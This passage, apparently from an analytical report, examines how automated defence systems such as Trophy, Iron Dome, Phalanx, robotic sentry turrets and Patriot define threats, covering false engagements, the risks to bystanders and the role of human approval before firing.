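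Boulanin and Verbruggen credit the lower losses to Trophy. Feickert quotes a more cautious assessment, which also credits the vehicles' armour and, probably, Israel's heavy fire against missile teams. Israel also fought different enemies, Hezbollah in the first war and Hamas in the second. The M113 is a weak comparison because its armour is far thinner than a Merkava's. Trophy very likely helped, but comparing the two wars cannot show how much.

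Israel has used Trophy in much longer campaigns since October 2023, but the public evidence from them is mostly anecdotal. Yury Lyamin, an analyst at a Moscow defence think tank, says Trophy intercepted guided missiles in Lebanon but did not react at all to approaching FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. His comments appear in *Комплекс активной защиты "Арена-М" показывает себя лучше зарубежных аналогов* (2026), an article promoting a Russian rival to Trophy in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. His observation is plausible for a threat profile written around rockets, but it does not establish which version of Trophy those tanks carried.

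### The danger to people nearby

The Rafael executive told Breaking Defense that even when an intercepted warhead explodes, the risk of harm to nearby troops or civilians is less than 1 per cent. Rafael also described documented cases in which a tank commander was unhurt even though he had his head out of the hatch, or was climbing out, during an interception. Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks that carry Trophy.

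The article does not define "nearby" or give the number of tests behind the figure. Even if each interception carried a 1 per cent risk of injury, independent of the others, 50 interceptions would have about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one injury.

There is little independent evidence. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but Feickert reports that the Marine Corps expected to need extra armour to shield exposed crew members from Trophy's blast. Army officials also had reservations about Rafael's performance claims because the claims rested only on Israeli testing and experience. DOT&E's public reports for 2018 to 2020 give no injury rate to check the 1 per cent figure against. The Army's exercise with a Trophy-equipped platoon did not simulate casualties, which made it harder to work out how troops should operate around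 the tanks.

Army officials told Feickert that the incoming warhead might do much more damage to the surroundings than the small interceptor. An RPG that hits a tank explodes close to the soldiers sheltering behind it, so intercepting it might leave them safer. This argument doesn't apply to a false engagement, where all of the danger comes from the interceptor.

Commanders can avoid the danger by switching the system off near infantry or in towns, but Feickert points out that this would limit its usefulness there. Attackers in towns can also get close enough to leave a crew almost no time to react.

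### Widening the definition for drones

Drones make it hard to set a minimum speed for threats, both for tank protection systems and for ship guns. A minimum of, say, 100 m/s would include rockets and exclude birds, falling branches and most debris, but it would also miss an FPV drone, which may attack at 30 m/s, a speed at which birds can fly.

Direction also becomes less useful. Most rockets soldiers fire from the ground arrive on a shallow path, but a drone can dive onto the roof of a turret, so the profile can no longer exclude objects that come down steeply. A drone can also circle or hover before it attacks, so its path at one moment is a weak guide to whether it will hit the vehicle.

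The number of harmless objects then matters much more. Suppose a tank's radar tracks 5 attack drones in a day, along with 1,000 birds, bits of debris and friendly drones moving at similar speeds. If the software classifies 1 per cent of the harmless objects as threats, it produces 10 false engagements, or two for every real attack, even if it catches all five attack drones. Each false engagement uses up an interceptor and may endanger people outside the tank.

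Slow targets give the radar time to take more measurements before the system has to fire. A drone at 30 m/s takes 2 seconds to cover 60 m, compared with 0.3 seconds for the hypothetical rocket. Spinning propellers also leave a distinctive pattern in a radar echo, which could help to tell a drone from a bird, but not an enemy drone from a friendly one of the same model.

Rafael announced a drone defence for Trophy in October 2024 and a further upgrade in January 2025. Forecast International's *New Counter-Drone Capability and New Markets Raise Profile of Advanced Vehicle Protection* (2025) says the upgrade covers commercial drones, one-way attack drones and larger fixed-wing aircraft. Rafael had not confirmed the method, but Forecast International suggests it may involve jamming or directed energy, such as a laser. If it is jamming, Rafael could widen the profile for drones without the system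 firing metal slugs at birds that match it. The War Zone's *This Is The Army's New M2A4E1 Bradley That Features Iron Fist Protection* says Iron Fist may also help against drones.

Russia has tried its wider definition in combat. Arena-M has an anti-drone mode, and Lyamin says it worked on a T-72 tank that was moving fairly fast. However, Российская газета's *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026) reports that there are no summary data on its use in battle yet and that engineers are still finding and fixing faults. Novinky's *Rusko vylepšilo protidronovou obranu tanků, na průlom to nestačilo* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a Russian attempt to break through near Dobropillia that summer. Ukrainian forces destroyed one tank fitted with Arena-M but had to use more drones to do it, which suggests that the system stopped some of them. None of these accounts reports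 how often Arena-M fired at something that was not an attack.

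## Counting what an incoming rocket would hit

A guard system on a ship or tank only has to calculate whether a missile will hit that vehicle. A system that protects a town or military base covers a much larger area, and many of the rockets that enter that area will land in empty fields. Shooting at all of them would use up ammunition and drop debris on people below. Some systems therefore also check whether a projectile would land on anything worth protecting before they count it as a threat.

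The best-known example is Iron Dome, an Israeli system that has defended towns against short-range rockets since 2011. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, describes a battery as a radar, a control unit and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. One battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres.

### Predicting the point of impact

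An unguided rocket cannot steer. Once its motor burns out, only gravity, air resistance and wind affect its path, so a computer that knows its position and velocity can calculate where it will come down. Without air, a rocket at height z that is climbing at speed u will land after a time

t = (u + √(u² + 2gz)) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying t by the horizontal speed gives the distance it still has to travel. A real system also has to allow for drag, which depends on the rocket's shape and weight.

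Small measurement errors matter most early in the flight. Without air resistance, range grows with the square of the launch speed, so a 1 per cent error in speed moves the predicted impact point by about 2 per cent of the range, or 200 m for a rocket that flies 10 km. The prediction improves as the radar takes more measurements and the remaining flight gets shorter, but waiting leaves less time to intercept.

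The control unit then compares the predicted impact point with a map. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes a display that shows the operator each rocket's projected impact point, the protected areas and the areas where a rocket can safely fall. The system marks a rocket in red if it threatens a protected area. Within a few seconds it assesses more than 800 possible interceptions and recommends one that avoids no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. The operator must approve the launch in this mode, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the mode depends on the type of threat and how soon it will arrive.

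Iron Dome does not treat most incoming rockets as threats. According to CSIS, armed groups in Gaza launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds at Israel in the summer of 2014. Iron Dome classed around 800 as threats to populated areas and shot down 735 of them. Firing just one $50,000 interceptor at each of the other 3,700 would have cost $185 million.

Israel usually quotes a success rate of about 90 per cent, which covers only the rockets that Iron Dome tried to intercept. If the system wrongly predicted that a rocket would land in a field and the rocket hit a house, the rate would not fall. A full count of missed threats would also have to cover the rockets that Iron Dome let through as harmless.

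### When a shot is worth firing

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that the rocket will hit something of value, L the loss if it does, and C the cost and danger of firing. The guard should fire when

p × L > C

In an invented example, a rocket is flying towards a housing block with an open field in front of it. A hit on the block would cause $5 million in losses, including an agreed value for deaths and injuries. Firing costs $150,000, which covers two interceptors at $50,000 each and $50,000 in expected debris damage. Firing is therefore worthwhile if the rocket has more than a 3 per cent chance of hitting the block. A hit on the field would destroy $5,000 of crops, so a rocket certain to land there would not be worth intercepting.

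The guard cannot predict the landing point with certainty, however. The table assumes that the rocket is lined up with the block and that its actual landing point varies around the predicted one in a bell curve. The "typical error" is the standard deviation of that curve.

| Predicted point | Typical error | Chance of hitting the block | Expected loss | Fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the block | 50 m | 68% | $3.4 million | Yes |
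| Middle of the block | 200 m | 20% | $1.0 million | Yes |
| Field, 300 m short of the block | 50 m | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | No |
| Field, 300 m short of the block | 200 m | 4.4% | $220,000 | Yes |

The last two rows have the same predicted point and the same costs, but the larger error makes the shot worthwhile. A designer who uses a map instead of probabilities can get a similar result by drawing the protected area larger than the block. In this example, the margin in front of the block should be about 95 m if the typical error is 50 m, and about 340 m if it is 200 m. A guard with a less accurate radar has to treat more of the field as housing, so it will fire at more harmless rockets.

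The harm from intercepting a rocket is uncertain too. The Tamir explodes near its target instead of striking it, and DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* notes that the falling debris can still do considerable damage. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* quotes an Israeli security official on the damage from debris of Iranian missiles intercepted in 2026: "those damages are hardly being counted at all". Those missiles were much larger than the rockets Iron Dome usually faces, but debris from smaller rockets raises the same problem. If planners leave debris out of C, the guard will fire too readily.

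The comparison also counts only losses in places that someone has marked on the map. In November 2020, militants fired seven rockets towards the US embassy in Baghdad, which a land-based version of the Phalanx gun was defending. Rogoway (2020), in *Centurion's Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets*, reports that some of the rockets killed a child and wounded other civilians outside the Green Zone, the protected district around the embassy. Those rockets may have been out of the gun's reach, but the gun checks whether a projectile threatens its defended area, so it may not treat a rocket heading for a neighbouring street as a threat even if the rocket is within range.

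### Phalanx on land

The US military sent the land-based Phalanx, also known as Centurion, to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It was part of a larger network that predicted where rounds would land. According to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 assessment by DOT&E, the network could warn people at seven bases to take cover but could fire on incoming rounds at only one of them.

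The land version of the naval gun defends an area and not just itself, so it must predict a target's point of impact as well as test its motion. Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation for the manufacturer Raytheon, describes it as engaging targets in flight "that can intercept defended area". A mortar round cannot turn, so the naval ambiguity between "will hit" and "could hit" mostly disappears, leaving only the error in the prediction. Martin also lists programmable sectors in which the gun will not fire.

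The land version engages only projectiles in the air, while the naval one also engages boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to the greater risk of mistakes on land, which fits better than a difference in hardware, since Martin puts the overlap between the two gun mounts at 99.9 per cent. The presentation even names light armoured vehicles and armed boats among the threats that a guard for such sites should be able to defeat. Most vehicles on a road past a base in Baghdad belong to civilians, and the one carrying a bomb cannot be identified from a radar track. Almost anything that falls towards the base on a ballistic path is an attack, and nobody is on board.

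The risk to bystanders also determined the choice of ammunition. Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, and most of them miss. At sea, the gun fires solid metal penetrators, and the misses fall into the water. NavWeaps gives these rounds a maximum range of 5.5 km, so over a city they could land several districts away. The land version fires explosive shells that destroy themselves when their tracer, a burning compound in the base, goes out. According to Rogoway, the navy's rounds reach further and hit harder, so the land version gives up some performance to protect people on the ground.

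Martin claims at one point in the slides that the self-destructing shells eliminate collateral damage and at another that they reduce it. The weaker claim is more believable, because a shell that blows itself up still drops fragments and some shells may fail to explode. The ammunition lowers C in the comparison, which makes it reasonable to fire at less certain threats.

### The false activation of March 2018

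Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel fired a series of interceptors although no rockets were coming from Gaza. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise, and the Israeli army concluded that the system had reacted to machine-gun fire.

Reports disagree on how many interceptors were launched. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives approximately 20, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, gives 10. The JC's *Systems malfunction thought to have triggered multiple missile launch towards Gaza* (2018) reports more than a dozen. The headline of The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives 11, but the article describes videos of at least three salvos, of five, three and four missiles, or 12 in total. If the videos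 show separate salvos, 10 is too low. The figure of 20 is possible but unconfirmed.

Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said there had been no human or technical error. The army had made the system more sensitive because of unrest and planned demonstrations in Gaza. The radar picked up something flying on a high, ballistic path towards Zikim, an Israeli community near the border, and the crew had five seconds to decide whether to fire. Haimovich defended the battery commander's decision to do so.

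The explanation is plausible, since bullets fired upwards also follow a ballistic path and land in a predictable place. The War Zone adds that the radar can track objects as small as mortar rounds and that a dense stream of bullets might have set it off, but it found the army's account a little odd and suspected there might be another cause. If the account is right, the main mistake was in L, not p. The system may have correctly predicted that something would land near Zikim but mistaken a few bullets for a rocket, which would do far more damage.

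In Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Haimovich also says that money does not enter into the decision to fire, and that in calm periods the army will intercept threats it would leave alone in an emergency. This is consistent with the comparison, because in a war an interceptor fired at a doubtful target may not be available when a real rocket arrives.

Besides using up interceptors, the mistake set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross points out that false alarms may make people less likely to obey real ones. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions. The army said it took all fire towards Israel seriously, so it may have been responding to the gunfire itself, but Gross suggests it may have wrongly believed that Hamas had aimed the exercise at Israel.

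The army announced no specific correction, though Haimovich told Zitun that the forces would learn from the event. The Jewish Press quotes the general as saying the next day that the system "was and is over-sensitive", in line with the army's regular assessments, which suggests that the setting stayed high. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) describes an earlier mistake of this kind, in which a battery fired one interceptor in response to gunfire inside Gaza after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive.

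### Friendly drones and friendly shells

Predicting an impact point is much less useful against drones, because they can steer and so have no fixed landing point. The guard has to rely more on what the object appears to be. In May 2021, during an 11-day war with Hamas, Iron Dome shot down enemy drones for the first time and also destroyed an Israeli Skylark, a small reconnaissance drone. The army confirmed the mistake, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). The War Zone considered it very unlikely that drones of that size carry IFF equipment.

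An Iron Dome Tamir missile also nearly hit an Israeli F-15 fighter in the same war. Shoval (2021), in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*, reports that crews on the ground noticed the error seconds before the missile would have hit and ordered it to destroy itself. Operators can stop a Tamir after launch, which they cannot do with a burst from a gun.

Similar mistakes continued on the Lebanese border. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* (2024), which draws on the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, reports that Iron Dome destroyed another Skylark drone near Shlomi and that senior officers admitted losing several more from the same unit. Interceptors had also hit flocks of migrating cranes, whose height, speed and faint radar echo resembled a drone's. One officer described the policy as "when there is doubt, we launch". The army had not released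 the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate how often Iron Dome fires at the wrong target.

Israel's own artillery has also caused false engagements. Israel National News published five reports of mistaken launches between late July and late September 2026, including *Interceptor launched at false target near Lebanese border* (2026). Its reports of 28 July, 5 August and 5 September attribute the launches to Israeli fire, while the 25 September report gives the cause only as a false identification. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, identifies the system in the September launch near Gaza as Iron Dome and the target as an Israeli shell. A shell aimed at a target inside Gaza should land outside any protected area in Israel, so an accurate prediction of its impact point would have excluded it unless the map also covered Israeli troops in Gaza.

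## Defining a person as a threat: robotic sentries

A rocket has nobody on board and its path shows roughly where it will do harm, but a person walking towards a fence gives a guard much less to measure. An infiltrator and a farmer can take the same path at the same speed. They differ in who they are and what they intend to do, which no camera records. To define a person as a threat, robotic sentries therefore depend heavily on where their owners put them.

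Most of the public record concerns three models. Samsung Techwin finished developing the SGR-A1, also called the SGR-1, for South Korea in 2006. DODAAM, another South Korean company, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. Rafael, the maker of Trophy, produces Sentry Tech, which Israel has used along the Gaza border since 2007.

### What the sensors detect

All three models combine ordinary and infrared cameras, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that they recognise people chiefly by heat and movement. Shape also matters. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern-recognition software that lets the SGR-A1 distinguish people from animals and other objects. Samsung Techwin's sales brochure *Samsung SGR Series* adds vehicles to the list and says the turret can choose and track priority targets automatically.

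*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives the SGR-A1 a detection range of about two miles (3.2 km) by day and one mile (1.6 km) at night. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night for the DODAAM turret.

None of the three can tell a soldier from a civilian. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to sort friend from foe by features of the uniform, but distance makes that difficult. A badge 5 cm across at 3 km looks the same size as a 1.7 mm dot at 100 m. Boulanin and Verbruggen also repeat a report that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Army Guide lists its sensors as a thermal camera, a colour camera, a laser illuminator and a range finder, none of which detects explosives directly. At best, the thermal camera might show that something bulky is blocking the body's heat, but a backpack or a thick coat could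 look similar.

### Location as the main test

Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 turret to identify any human in the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) as an enemy. The DMZ is a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. In *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) quotes Samsung engineer Myung Ho Yoo: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

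A person can then act to avoid being treated as a threat. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the turret tries to identify the intruder through voice recognition and an access code. The SGR-A1 can also reportedly recognise surrender, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Otherwise, an operator watching the video decides.

A short calculation shows how much of the work the zone is doing. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person who matches the profile is hostile:

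odds after the match = odds in the zone × P(match | hostile) / P(match | harmless)

A hostile person and a harmless one are equally warm and equally human in shape, so detecting those traits barely changes the odds that a person is hostile. Better cameras would find more people and mistake fewer of them for deer, but the odds of hostility would still depend on the zone.

Suppose that four out of five people who enter a fortified strip are hostile. The odds that a person there is hostile are 4 to 1, and a match by the turret's camera does not change them. On grazing land where one visitor in 1,000 is hostile, the same turret with the same software would wrongly treat 999 of every 1,000 people it matched as threats.

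A password can help distinguish hostile people from harmless ones. If 90 per cent of harmless people gave the right answer and no hostile person did, failing to answer correctly would multiply the odds that someone was hostile by 10. About 98 per cent of those who failed would then be hostile in the fortified strip, but only 1 per cent on the grazing land. Even 1 per cent is too high an estimate, because the password is meant to protect the guard's own patrols and a farmer has no reason to know it. Silence is as ambiguous as it is with IFF, since the person may be deaf, too far away to hear or unable to understand the language.

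Velez-Green accepts that the presumption depends on the place. He defends it in the DMZ because the zone is so heavily fortified that it holds no civilians, and most North Korean refugees leave through China. He thinks a turret that fired without approval would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where few of the people crossing are military threats.

### A defector, a farmer and a wounded soldier

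Defectors are the obvious exception in Korea. Brehm points out that North Koreans have occasionally crossed the DMZ to defect, including a soldier who walked across in June 2015, and that a South Korean civilian has crossed it too. The soldier matches the threat profile in every respect. Uniform recognition would make a system more likely to mistake him for a threat, because he is wearing the enemy's uniform.

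A defector's safety depends on the surrender gesture. He has to know that the sentry gun is there, stop, and raise his hands in view of the camera. If he believes his own side is about to shoot him in the back, he may run instead. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of a soldier acting out a surrender in a test of the SGR-1, but no public figure shows how often the software recognises the gesture at night, in rain or from behind.

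The people who match such a rule can be very different from its intended targets. During the Cold War, for example, East Germany lined its border with mines and tripwire-triggered fragmentation devices. The former head of its border troops later argued that these were a precaution against a NATO attack, and that fences and signs kept people from wandering in by accident. Many of those who died on that border were East Germans trying to leave.

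The farmer poses a different problem because he may not know he has entered a zone. Brehm discusses a case from Turkey in which the army had mined a village's grazing land, fenced it, put up warning signs and told the villagers. The European Court of Human Rights still found these measures "clearly insufficient" to keep out civilians, including children. Along the Gaza border, Israel reportedly treated wide areas as closed to Palestinians, but their edges on the Gaza side had no fence or clear markings, so a farmer there could not have known where the presumption began.

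People apply the zone presumption as well. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, published an infantryman's account of two young women in an orchard in southern Gaza in 2014, 800 or 900 metres from his force's perimeter. Lookouts could not see them well, so the commander sent up a drone, which showed them walking and talking with phones. Soldiers killed them. More recently, an Israeli captain, Yotam Vilk, said in a documentary that troops in Gaza had stopped applying the army's old standard of "means, intent and ability" to cause harm. According to TRT World, he said the test had become "someone walking where it's not allowed". A robotic sentry's profile is close to that second test, because it contains nothing that measures intent and little that measures means.

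The wounded soldier is the hardest of the three cases for the software. The laws of war protect a fighter left defenceless by wounds, whether or not he surrenders. But he may be unable to lift his arms or answer a challenge, and so have no way to avoid being treated as a threat. His body is still warm and inside the zone. If the profile requires movement, he may stop matching it when he lies still and match it again when he starts to crawl. A medic who comes to fetch him matches it the whole time.

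In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, Brehm writes that once an army has cleared an area for such a weapon, people inside it may have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts the burden on the attacker, who must presume that people are protected when in doubt. All three people described above could face this burden. The defector might meet it with a gesture, but the farmer may not know it exists and the wounded soldier may be physically unable to meet it.

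### Who gives the order to fire

DODAAM first built the Super aEgis II to carry out the whole sequence by itself. It would question and warn the person through a speech system, and could then fire without anyone's approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised the turret to offer all three operating modes. In the human-approval mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the firing command by hand. This password is different from the one an intruder might speak to an SGR-A1.

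According to the maker, DODAAM, cited in a 2015 BBC article, every user had chosen to require human approval, though a user could later change this setting. Brehm adds that the company's engineers saw the need for a human as "a temporary state". Still, the buyers, who would have to answer for a wrongful shooting, asked for the limit themselves.

Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could ever fire by itself. Velez-Green cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research and several news organisations that say it could. He also infers this from Yoo's remark in 2007 that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision about shooting. The inference is weak, since an engineer could say the same of a machine deliberately built without the ability to decide. Samsung denied in 2010 that the turret could fire by itself. Its brochure describes the weapon as an optional extra that an operator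 can use remotely to hold off intruders while soldiers are on the way. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a turret that can only alert an operator, and report that each one needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Velez-Green concedes that the question is open, though he suspects that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode. The evidence better supports the account that soldiers used the turret with human approval.

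Robotic sentries mostly don't face the time pressure that justifies automatic fire on ships and tanks. Velez-Green puts the range of the SGR-A1's machine gun at 800 m. By day, the turret could detect a person walking 3.2 km away, who at 1.5 m/s would take about 27 minutes to come within range. A runner on open ground would take 8 minutes. Woods, hills and fog would cut these times sharply, but an operator would often have minutes to look, give a warning and wait for a reply.

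Velez-Green argues for letting the turret fire subject to a human veto because a mass attack could overwhelm the people approving shots. One operator may watch several turrets, and intruders could appear at many points at once. The presumption that anyone in the zone is hostile would also be most accurate during an invasion, when nearly everyone there would be. The argument for speed is weak on an ordinary night, when a lone figure may be a defector. Velez-Green acknowledges that a veto might come too late to save the first innocent people a turret shot and would mainly prevent further deaths.

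### The dispute over the Korean deployment

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that neither Korean model was ever fielded in the DMZ, because the armistice bans weapons there, and that the SGR-A1 had been retired by 2017. Many other accounts place the SGR-A1 in the DMZ.

There is good evidence for a trial at the border. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) quotes a South Korean defence ministry spokesman confirming that the military had been testing such robots "along the border". The South Korean news agency Yonhap put the unit, which cost 400 million won (about $330,000), at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) places it on the zone's southern side, but also relies on Yonhap, so it does not independently confirm Yonhap's account.

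The armistice is weak evidence against deployment inside the DMZ, because both Koreas have built guard posts there since the 1960s. Boulanin and Verbruggen say instead that South Korea tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet one of the two articles they cite for that is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Loose wording may explain part of the conflict. A turret just outside the southern boundary would be "along" the DMZ but not in it, and with a range of 800 m, it could still cover much of the zone's southern half.

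It is much less certain that the army kept the turrets after the trial. The trade publication SecurityInformed reports successful deployments along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone, but its source is Samsung Techwin. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. Snopes' *robots with guns* (2017) says only that the SGR-A1 was "said to be deployed" along the DMZ. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention that it was retired, but cite no source in that passage.

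Accounts of where the Super aEgis II is deployed also conflict. Boulanin and Verbruggen report exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the turret guards air bases and other important sites. Brehm, citing the maker's website, places it in the DMZ, and StrategyPage (2020) says the South Korean army bought most of the turrets for use there. StrategyPage also describes a 2020 border incident in which a "system problem" stopped South Korean troops from firing a remotely controlled 12.7 mm machine gun. It appears to identify the gun as a Super aEgis II, without saying so outright. Whatever the model, the army had a remotely controlled gun at the border by then, and troops had already decided to fire when it failed.

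None of these accounts describes either Korean turret firing at a person. The turrets' threat definitions have therefore had no public test in combat, so the absence of reported mistakes is not evidence that the definitions work.

### Remote guns around Gaza

Sentry Tech has a clearer deployment history. Israel mounted the guns on towers along the fence and linked them to ground sensors and drones. *Remote-controlled killing* (Cook, 2010) describes towers every few hundred metres and young female soldiers who aimed and fired the guns with a joystick from a distant operations room. The army called the system "Spot and Shoot".

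According to Brehm, after a sensor alert the operator had to verify the target through the gun's own camera before pulling the trigger. The operator could also speak to the person, give a warning and watch the response. One early report described the eventual aim as a "closed-loop" system with no human involved, but Brehm found that in practice a person still fired every shot.

Requiring human approval establishes who decides to fire, but not which criteria they use. Israeli soldiers were allegedly allowed to shoot anyone who entered the closed areas. An operator following such a rule would check that the figure on the screen was a person inside the line, which the sensors had largely established already. Approval adds information only when the operator looks for something the profile leaves out, such as a child's height or a farmer's tools, and is free to hold fire because of it.

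Deaths from Sentry Tech are hard to count. Brehm cites a Palestinian Centre for Human Rights report of attacks on people up to about 1.5 km inside the fence, but does not distinguish fire from the towers and fire by soldiers on the ground.

Reports on a newer set of guns are more specific. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, reports that Israel had put remotely operated machine guns on 23 cranes in Gaza, which a local journalist said went up around mid-June. Researchers at the same Palestinian centre documented several cases in which the guns fired on civilian areas, killing and injuring people. UNICEF said one of the guns shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. The reports describe the guns as remotely operated, so a person, not software, apparently chose the targets. Carroll does not identify the gun model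 or describe the operators' rules for opening fire.

### Turrets built against drones

Bullfrog, a newer turret made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is an automated machine gun for shooting down small and medium-sized drones. TechSpot reported in 2026 that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for a mobile air-defence system, under an initial contract worth $6.2 million, and that the Army and Navy were already deploying it. The turret detects, identifies and tracks a target by itself, then presents it to an operator for approval.

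Footage from Allen Control Systems shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company confirmed that Bullfrog can identify and target people, but said it cannot engage them "without human oversight". That phrase could cover a human veto as well as human approval, although the company says elsewhere that an operator must give the command to fire. The company also attributes the restriction to "software protections", so the limit on shooting at people, like DODAAM's three modes, appears to be in the software, not the hardware.

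Ukraine has also built automated turrets against Russian drones. In 2025 United24, the government's fundraising platform, presented one called Sky Sentinel as a gun that finds, tracks and shoots down attack drones with little human involvement. Ukrainian soldiers operate other turrets, such as the ShaBlya, by remote control from shelter and use them against ground targets.

| Turret | What it looks for | Reported operating mode | What it may engage without approval |
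|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | People and vehicles | Human approval, according to Samsung; some reports describe automatic fire | Nothing confirmed |
| Super aEgis II | People | All three available; all users chose human approval, according to DODAAM | Nothing in that mode; people in the other two |
| Sentry Tech | People | Human approval | Nothing |
| Bullfrog | Drones, people and other ground targets | Human approval, according to its maker | Nothing |
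| Sky Sentinel | Drones | Little human involvement, according to United24 | Apparently drones |

Designers have reason to treat drones and people differently because drones approach much faster. Bullfrog's gun has an effective range of 800 m. A drone at 50 m/s crosses that distance in 16 seconds, and several may arrive together, while a person running at 5 m/s needs 160 seconds. A turret could reasonably fire at drones unless a human vetoes it, but wait for human approval before firing at any person. The safety of people on the ground would then depend on the software telling a drone from a person, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

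## How broad to make the definition: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The rule for a robotic sentry can be as short as "a person inside the line", but a system that guards against missiles may face dozens of types that fly differently, and somebody has to decide how many the rule should cover. Armed forces usually keep such criteria secret. The main exception is Patriot, an American air defence system with a much longer range than a close-in weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and official inquiries published some of their findings on the threat definition.

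According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Both losses came from rules about missiles, because the software classed one jet as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

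### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings about the second jet. Ground crew had checked its IFF before the engines started, and the crew later confirmed that the switches were set correctly. But the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure with no cockpit warning.

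The pilot had just begun his descent and was about 5.5 km up when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but nobody had loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board thought this might explain why the codes had not been loaded. If the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, loading the codes would not have helped.

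The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and the track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. They launched, as their self-defence rules allowed, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the crew less than 10 seconds, but Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, mentions the figure while discussing ballistic missiles. The British board's figure is probably better because the board had the flight recorder and witness statements. The difference matters because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change, and they could hardly have waited if they had only ten seconds.

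### Criteria drawn from missiles worldwide

The British board mainly criticized the target profile for being too broad. The criteria came from the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Patriot's actual criteria are secret, but an invented example shows how a rule written to cover many missiles can also accept other flight paths. Suppose one missile dives steeply at 250 m/s and another approaches on a shallow path at 900 m/s. To cover both, a designer could accept any speed from 250 to 900 m/s and any angle from shallow to steep. The rule would then also accept a shallow descent at 250 m/s, which neither missile flies but a returning jet might. A profile can cover many weapons more narrowly if it has a separate condition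 for each, which in this example would exclude the slow, shallow descent.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that in the American inquiry, US Central Command, which ran the war, instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The two findings are compatible because the profile required both a missile-like flight path and no reply to IFF, and the Tornado met both conditions. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, and a tighter flight condition probably would have too. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported to Parliament, also said that no single cause was to blame.

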